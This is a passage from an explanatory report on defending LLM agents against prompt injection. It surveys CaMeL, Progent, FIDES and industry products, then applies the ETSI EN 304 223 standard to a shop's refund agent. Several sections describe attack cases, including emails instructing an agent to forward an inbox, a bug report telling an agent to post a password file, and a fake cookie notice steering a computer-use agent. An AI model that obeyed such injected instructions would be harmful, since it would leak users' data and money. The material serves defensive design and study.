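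User approvals are harder to measure. The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies, so their completion rates don't show how often a policy would have blocked or interrupted a task. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users can tire of approving actions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about designs that require ordinary users to think about security policies.

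Checking the plan before it runs can avoid some wasted work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step. CaMeLoT checks the possible paths through the plan in advance, finds one that breaks the rule, and gives it to the privileged model to correct. Because this check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

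### Simpler patterns

Many agents don't need a custom interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six patterns based on one rule: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The rule is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, which allows some such actions if the agent has no access to private data.

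| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never receives their results | Get the model to choose the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
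| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted results only by name | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change a value, unless a policy checks it as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

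The refund agent could combine some of these. A quarantined model could read each complaint and return only an order number and a reason from a short list, such as "damaged" or "late". Ordinary code could then check the order and calculate the refund. A customer could still lie about a broken lamp, but an email could not make the agent refund five other people's orders.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current types of language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

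### Progent: permissions that need approval to grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's planning unchanged and restricts its tool calls with rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

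1. The first rules let the agent search for Alice's email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email and use Slack.
3. These rules would give the agent more access, so they need approval. A solver, which is software that checks logical statements, makes this determination.
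4. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing messages only to that name, which takes effect automatically because it reduces the agent's access.
5. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent has no permission to send email, and adding it would require another approval.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but the person approving a change has to distinguish Alice's legitimate tasks from an attacker's request, and both arrive in emails. An operator can also set Progent to approve every change automatically, which removes this protection.

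*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't address attacks on the text an agent writes to its user. EchoLeak, for example, leaked the secret through an image in Copilot's answer. Progent's protection also depends on correct and complete rules.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information, as CaMeL does, but lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Data based on several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

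Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of preventing a leak that doesn't involve injected text. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains confidential sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't entitled to them. Alex and Priya are permitted to read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco are permitted to read Marco's. Only Alex is permitted to read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

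FIDES stores untrusted results in variables so that they don't affect the label of the model's context. The model can pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable directly, but this makes its context untrusted, so policies may block its later actions.

A policy may accept a yes or no from the quarantined model where it would refuse free text, because it is much harder to smuggle an instruction into a single bit of information. A false answer can still do harm. If the question is whether a customer deserves a refund, an attacker can get an undeserved one by making the model answer "yes".

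With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES. When policies were active, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks turned off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. FIDES was therefore somewhat less useful than an unprotected agent, but it made strict policies more practical. Its secrecy guarantee covers direct copying of data but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of actions.

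### Products in 2026

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with hidden instructions to read a password file and post its contents as a public comment. The model may read the file, but its contents are private, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

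The feature has a risky default, because the framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label them. A missing label therefore causes no visible problem, much like Moltbook's missing access rules. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled data as untrusted, which would be safer but would block more legitimate actions until developers add the labels.

GitHub's MCP server can now label its results too, and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has experimental support for enforcing policies on some of the server's tools. The server labels content from public code repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This would stop the attack Willison described, in which private code is stolen through public issues. But a private repository can also contain outside text, such as a customer's bug report that an employee copied into an issue,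 and the server would wrongly label that text as trusted.

Google has borrowed part of the idea for its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that can veto the agent's actions. This model receives information about each proposed action but no raw web content, so a malicious page can't inject instructions into it directly. Google Cloud presents it as one of the protections in the browser's automatic browsing feature. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so an injected instruction can still change the plan. Protection then depends on the separate model detecting the problem, on limits on which sites the agent can use, and on confirmation of sensitive actions.

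### How much flexibility an agent can give up

Critics of fixed plans object that agents are useful because they can respond to what they find. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list, and it can't complete the tasks if it has to ignore instructions in the list.

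One reply is that many tasks are more predictable than they seem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes a plan with branches for likely situations, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo.

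The method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. This shows that planning ahead is possible even on a changing screen, but few users would accept losing over 40% of an agent's performance. The extra branches also gave attackers more ways to steer the agent. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open a malicious site, without adding anything to the plan. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

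Better models may lose fewer tasks. Stronger models generally did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, presumably because they anticipated more of what could happen. But better planning can't solve the to-do list problem, since even a perfect planner doesn't know what the list contains.

Progent and FIDES are more flexible because they let the agent change its plan, and they check the consequences. Tallam and Miller propose matching the checks to the risk, so that an agent could read a calendar freely but would need strong approval to transfer money. Microsoft argues that firm rules can give agents more freedom overall, because people need to approve only the actions that break a rule. That seems right for an agent whose operator now reviews every action, but not for one that already runs without approvals.

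The refund agent could do most of its work under a fixed plan, since nearly every case involves the same few steps and a person can handle the rest. A fixed plan would restrict a coding agent much more, because its next step depends on error messages and documentation. Labels and approvals suit it better than a complete plan, though a developer working with unfamiliar code may then face many of the approval prompts that these designs were supposed to reduce.

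## ETSI EN 304 223: security by design applied to one agent

A fixed plan limits what an injected email can make the refund agent do. Somebody at the shop still has to set the agent's refund limit, decide what its database account can read, and cancel its keys when the shop stops using it. Security by design means building such requirements and checks into every stage of development instead of adding them afterwards. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applies this approach to AI. ETSI is one of three standards organisations the European Union officially recognises.

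### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. The government wrote the code as the basis for a global ETSI standard, and built it on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued in 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and the full standard in December. The standard kept the code's 13 principles and nearly all of its wording.

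The current version of ETSI EN 304 223 is V2.1.1. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. This makes it a national standard across Europe but not a law. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

Some European standards have more legal weight than EN 304 223. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. ETSI uses the label "Harmonised European Standard" for its July 2026 draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants*, but not for EN 304 223. A company that follows every provision of EN 304 223 therefore still has to show separately that it complies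 with EU law.

### Five roles, 13 principles and 72 provisions

The standard divides responsibility among five groups, and one organisation can belong to several.

| Role | Who belongs to it | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model's supplier, and the shop that built the agent |
| System operator | Anyone who deploys or maintains the system | The shop |
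| Data custodian | Anyone who controls the data's permissions and integrity | The team that runs the order database |
| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | Customer service staff and customers |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that the system affects only indirectly | The courier whose tracking server the agent queries |

The 13 principles cover five stages.

| Stage | Principles |
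|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities. |
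| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

These principles contain 72 provisions, the same number that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gives for the April specification. Forty-nine contain a requirement, marked by the word "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". For example, the shop has to log what the agent does, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs. The shop also has to test the agent before deployment, but using independent testers and testing again after a major update are optional.

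None of the provisions in EN 304 223 mentions agents or tool calls, and indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction. ETSI (2026) nevertheless titled an October conference session "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". The most relevant provision requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that are necessary for its function. This is least privilege in general terms, so the shop has to work out what it means for a refund.

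### Which rules apply, and from when

Several other documents partly overlap with EN 304 223. NIST published SP 800-218A in July 2024 to extend its general framework for secure software development to generative AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include software. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 collects AI developers' advice on agents.

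| Document | Status | Dates | Does it bind the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | Voluntary | January 2025 | No |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary | December 2025 | No, unless a contract requires it |
| SP 800-218A | Voluntary | July 2024 | No, unless a contract requires it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; full application in December 2027 | Probably not, for an agent it doesn't sell |
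| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Advice | June 2026 | No |

*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's duties fall mainly on manufacturers that sell products in the EU. A shop that runs its own agent probably doesn't have these duties, but a company that sold the same agent to a hundred shops might well have them.

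The refund agent also seems to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. In July 2026, an EU regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed one of the grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. AI used only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a product's safety component.

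The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the harmonised standards were late. Only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI began the approval process in August for 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act.

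Companies subject to both laws can avoid some duplicate work. If a high-risk system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them, it also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates this provision to 2 August 2026, 16 months before any high-risk system has to comply with Article 15.

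### Design: a threat model for the refund agent

In Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026), Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, blames problems with agents on people who give them too much freedom, overlook what their tools can do or make mistakes in their design. A threat model helps a team notice such mistakes before writing any code. It is a written account of what a system must protect, from whom, and where it can be attacked.

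EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to analyse threats. Its example attacks are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which corrupt or reveal training data. These attacks matter less to a shop that buys a trained model. The shop should start its threat model by assuming that the model may follow any instruction that reaches it.

| Asset | Entry point | Attacker | Failure | Control |
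|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's money | Text of an email | A customer or a stranger | The agent refunds orders nobody complained about | The payment service enforces limits and pays only the original card |
| Other customers' details | Email with a forged sender | Someone posing as a customer | The agent puts another person's order in its reply | The lookup returns only the confirmed customer's orders |
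| Order database | Order number in a tool call | Anyone who can email the shop | The database runs SQL hidden in the number | Format check, parameterised query and read-only account |
| Later cases | Delivery note or stored memory | An earlier customer | A false note changes how the agent treats other people | Notes hold fixed fields and stay with one customer |
| Keys and passwords | Flaw in a framework or package | Someone exploiting a published flaw | The attacker copies keys or runs code | Few secrets in the process, prompt updates and isolation |
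| The model's context | Courier's tool server | The server's dishonest new owner | Tracking results contain instructions | The program keeps only the delivery status and date |
| Refund rules and system prompt | The shop's code repository | Someone with a stolen login | The attacker raises the refund limit | A second person approves each change |
| Staff time and model budget | The public mailbox | Anyone | Thousands of emails run up costs | Limits on cases per sender and spending per day |

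Each control should lead to a requirement that somebody can test. "Prevent fraudulent refunds" is too vague, but the first row can become a function like this one in the payment service:

```
refund(case, order, amount):
    refuse if order.customer is not case.customer
    refuse if amount is zero or less
    refuse if order.refunded + amount > order.price
    refuse if refunds_today + amount > daily_limit
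    ask a person if amount > approval_limit
    pay amount to order.original_card
    add amount to order.refunded and refunds_today
```

The model supplies the order and the amount, but the program must determine `case.customer` itself. It could send a confirmation link to the address on the order, which someone who forged the sender's name would not receive.

The third check compares the price with the total refunded so far. If the service limited only the size of each payment, an injected email could trigger ten refunds of €40 for a single €40 lamp. Two simultaneous calls could both pass the check before either updates the total, so the service has to handle refunds on the same order one at a time.

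The daily limit caps the loss from mistakes that nobody predicted. If it is €1,000 and staff check the refunds every morning, an unknown flaw should cost roughly €1,000 before somebody notices it. If nobody checks over the weekend, it could cost about €3,000.

The lookup function has to add the confirmed customer's identity to every query, because read-only database access doesn't stop one customer from seeing another's details. The database account should also be able to read just the fields the agent needs, such as items, prices and dates.

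A human must approve large refunds. Where oversight is a risk control, EN 304 223 requires technical measures to support it. The approval screen should take the price and earlier refunds from the database and show the customer's original words, because instructions injected into an email could corrupt the model's summary. Asking for approval only above a set amount keeps the number of requests small, which reduces the risk of what the Frontier Model Forum calls an illusion of oversight.

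The threat model needs to change when the agent does. If the shop later lets customers send photographs of broken lamps, an image becomes another way to deliver instructions to the agent. The standard requires a new analysis for any new setting or configuration option, and requires developers to manage the risk of functions the system doesn't need. Until the shop wants photographs, it can have the program discard them.

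Other documents add to the design stage:

- SP 800-218A builds on a framework in which developers model risks and write down security requirements before coding.
- The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and to sell it with secure default settings.
- Article 15 will require high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output. Separately, Article 4 of the AI Act requires any organisation that provides or deploys AI to support its staff's understanding of it, though not to guarantee a particular level.
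- The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the model's reasoning, where injected text can't override them. It also discusses granting permissions only while a task needs them. The payment service could accept refunds for an order only while its case is open.

### Development: reviews, checks and pinned packages

The shop's developers can now turn the threat model into code and tests. A second person should review every change to the refund function, the tool definitions and the system prompt. The standard recommends logging changes to prompts, which the developers can do by keeping prompts in the same version-controlled repository as the code.

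Automated checks should run on each change. They can include a data-flow rule that treats tool arguments as untrusted, a scan for leaked keys and a scan for packages with known flaws. The most useful tests for this agent may be the simplest. They call the refund function directly, without the model, and confirm that it refuses:

- an amount above the price paid;
- a second full refund for the same order;
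- a negative amount;
- an order belonging to another customer;
- the second of two simultaneous requests for the same money.

EN 304 223 requires training in secure coding, a secure supply chain and security testing, but no provision mentions code review or static analysis. The UK government describes its AI code of practice as an addendum to a separate one for software, which helps explain the gap. A company that adopted only the AI standard could overlook the ordinary mistakes behind most of the flaws in agent frameworks.

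NIST's framework fills much of this gap. It includes reviewing source code, testing the running program and checking third-party components. SP 800-218A adds practices for AI, such as confirming the integrity of training data and validating a model's inputs and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's general framework still relevant to agents.

The developers should pin every package to an exact version and verify its hash on installation. Pinned packages don't receive fixes automatically, so the shop also needs a dependency scanner and a named person who updates the pins.

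A model is harder to pin to one version than a package is, because the shop calls its model over a network and can't check which version it is using. EN 304 223 requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, but these help only companies that download the model. The shop can ask for a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and run its own tests before switching to another. The supplier's test results are not enough, because the standard requires operators and developers to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

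The Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to keep a list of the components in their software. With such a list, a company can find every affected product within minutes of a security advisory. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also calls for measures against poisoned data and models, where appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted third-party tools and suggests testing any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data.

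### Deployment: separate keys, isolation and hostile emails

The standard's deployment stage contains only the principle on communication. The shop has to tell customers how the agent uses and stores their data, and explain the agent's limitations and likely failures. Most of the technical measures for a launch appear under other stages.

Each function should have its own credentials, so that a leak from one doesn't expose the rest.

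| Part of the agent | What its credentials allow | What they don't allow |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reading selected fields of the orders table | Changing anything, or reading other tables |
| Refunds | Sending a request to the shop's payment service | Contacting the bank or card company directly |
| Email | Replying to the confirmed customer in an open case | Writing to new addresses or searching the mailbox |
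| Model | Calling one model, up to a daily spending limit | Managing the account or creating keys |

The agent should run in a container under its own user account. The shop can limit the agent's network access to an allowlist of the services it uses: the database, payment service, mail server, model supplier and courier. An attacker who takes over the agent's process through a flaw in the framework then has few places to send data. An allowed service could still pass data on, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak, so the shop should check what each service can do with a request.

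The logs need to record each tool call, its arguments, the customer and case, the model and prompt versions, and whether the payment service accepted the request. The agent should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. Because the logs contain personal data, access to them needs to be limited.

Before launch, testers should send the agent hostile emails, delivery notes and tracking results. These tests can reveal problems but can't prove that the model is safe. Even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be a little under 1%.

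The tests that bypass the model are much more conclusive, because if the payment service refuses every forbidden request in those tests, a new wording in an email won't change the outcome. Testing with hostile emails is still worthwhile, because they may lead the agent to do something harmful that the threat model omitted.

SP 800-218A offers little help here because it covers building models and integrating them into software, not running the finished system. NIST has since asked for public comments on the security of agents, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief cites a response that Anthropic submitted in March 2026. The brief suggests having an agent browse in a "logged out" mode, without the user's credentials. It also suggests using software to stop an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index, since an attacker may have built such an address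 to carry stolen data.

The Forum also points out that login systems such as OAuth assume predictable software and a single identity, either a person or a machine. An agent acts for someone else and chooses its own steps. For the refund agent, the order database would ordinarily record only that the agent's account made a query. The shop needs to attach the case and customer to each request if it wants to be able to trace who the agent was acting for.

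### Maintenance: disclosure, patches and new keys

EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The shop's policy could be a page with an email address, a promise to reply within a few days and a statement of what researchers may test. Jameson O'Reilly and researchers at Wiz both found Moltbook's open database within days, and a shop benefits if such people know whom to contact.

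Developers must also provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them. Anomaly fixed OpenCode's sign-in flaw as a routine change without an advisory, which seems to fall short of this requirement. If no update is available, the standard calls for a contingency plan. The shop should be able to turn off the refund function, or the whole agent, and pass emails to its staff. It should practise this at least once before an emergency.

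The Cyber Resilience Act adds deadlines for manufacturers. They start when a manufacturer learns that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | An early warning |
| Within 72 hours | General information and an initial assessment |
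| Within 14 days after a fix is available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| Within a month after the 72-hour notice | A final report on a severe incident |

Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source software, must also report to the extent that they take part in developing a product. This could be important for agent frameworks, many of which are open source. The reporting platform was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

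ENISA describes the result as notices to national response teams and to ENISA itself, although Brombach calls it a public report. The notices let authorities warn one another quickly but don't set a deadline for a repair. Attackers began using a Langflow flaw 20 hours after its disclosure in March 2026, and a reporting duty would not have given operators a fixed version any sooner. The shop still has to follow the advisories for its own software.

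EN 304 223 has no explicit provision on replacing keys, though the shop could treat this as part of the access controls the standard requires. A thief can use a stolen key until somebody cancels it. If the shop replaces a key every 90 days and a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief has 45 days on average. Access tokens that expire after an hour leave the thief much less time. After a suspected break-in, the shop should replace every key the agent could reach, whatever the schedule.

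Monitoring mostly means comparing the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. A sudden rise in refused refunds may mean that someone is testing the agent's limits, and a gradual rise in approved ones may follow a change of model. The standard recommends watching for both sudden and gradual changes. The Frontier Model Forum adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work at once, so people could concentrate on consequential or uncertain actions and let routine steps proceed.

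### Retirement: revoke access, then delete data

EN 304 223 requires an operator decommissioning a system to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration. It doesn't mention revoking access, which should come first. Deleting the agent's program does not cancel its keys, and a copy of those keys in an old backup could still give an attacker access to the payment service.

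1. Stop new emails from reaching the agent, and hand open cases to staff.
2. Cancel its keys and accounts at the database, payment service, mail server, model supplier and courier.
3. Confirm that each old key fails.
4. Delete the stored memories, test copies of customer data and any conversations kept by the model supplier.
5. Keep the refund records and logs that accounting or other law requires, with restricted access and a deletion date.

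The inventory that the standard requires during development makes the second step much easier, because nobody will cancel a key they have forgotten. If the shop gives the agent to another company instead, the standard's rule on transferring models and training data requires similar care. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to let users permanently remove their data and settings. Article 15, SP 800-218A and the Frontier Model Forum's brief add little specific to this stage.

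### Evidence of adoption and effect

The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation supported the proposed code and standard, and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure approval among people who chose to respond, not how many organisations follow the code. Adoption by national standards bodies is also weak evidence of use, because European rules require those bodies to adopt the standard.

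Evidence of an effect on security is weaker still. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) quotes Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee behind the standard, saying that organisations "can have full confidence" in the security of the resulting AI systems. Neither the standard nor the announcement includes a study comparing flaws before and after a team adopts such a process. The standard's own wording is more cautious than Cadzow's, acknowledging that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

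Such a comparison would be difficult to do well because a team that starts testing and publishes a disclosure policy will probably learn of more flaws at first, so a rising count could mean either worse code or better detection. Researchers could instead have the same independent testers attack agents from similar teams before and after some of those teams adopt the process. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems still lack standard tests, which would make the results harder to compare.

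Zhao and colleagues found that naming the exact weakness to avoid barely helped the coding agent they tested, so writing down a requirement is not enough. But the choice of web framework mattered most in Ong and Vikati's tests, which suggests that early design choices can make a large difference. Neither study tested an organisation following a standard.

### Whether compliance documents fix code

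Critics of compliance argue that a company can complete every document and still ship a dangerous agent. In *Ethical AI Is an Operational Discipline, not a Philosophy*, Wilkes (2026) makes the related point that safety requirements for AI in cybersecurity have to demonstrate "control, containment, and cleanup" and not just good intentions. Wilkes is the chief information security officer of the security vendor Aikido Security.

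EN 304 223 partly supports the critics. Operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk. They may use a poorly documented or secured component if they justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add other controls. A company could follow these provisions sincerely and still choose badly. Semantic Kernel's developers had a validator for hotel searches, so they could truthfully have ticked a checklist item on whether the framework validated its input.

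Supporters can reply that many flaws persist because nobody is responsible for them. For example, a threat model that named an owner for each control could have revealed the missing login check in AutoGen Studio. ETSI has also published a companion specification, TS 104 216, on assessing whether systems conform to the standard, which could make it harder to rely on unsupported statements.

The reply is convincing only if each document leads to a test. A threat model with the line "refunds are limited" does nothing by itself, but it may prevent a loss if it leads a developer to write the test for a second refund. Customers and auditors could therefore ask the shop to show that its payment service refuses a forbidden refund before they ask for its refund policy. For a small shop with one developer, the threat model, the direct tests and a list of keys would probably be more useful than answers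 to all 72 provisions.
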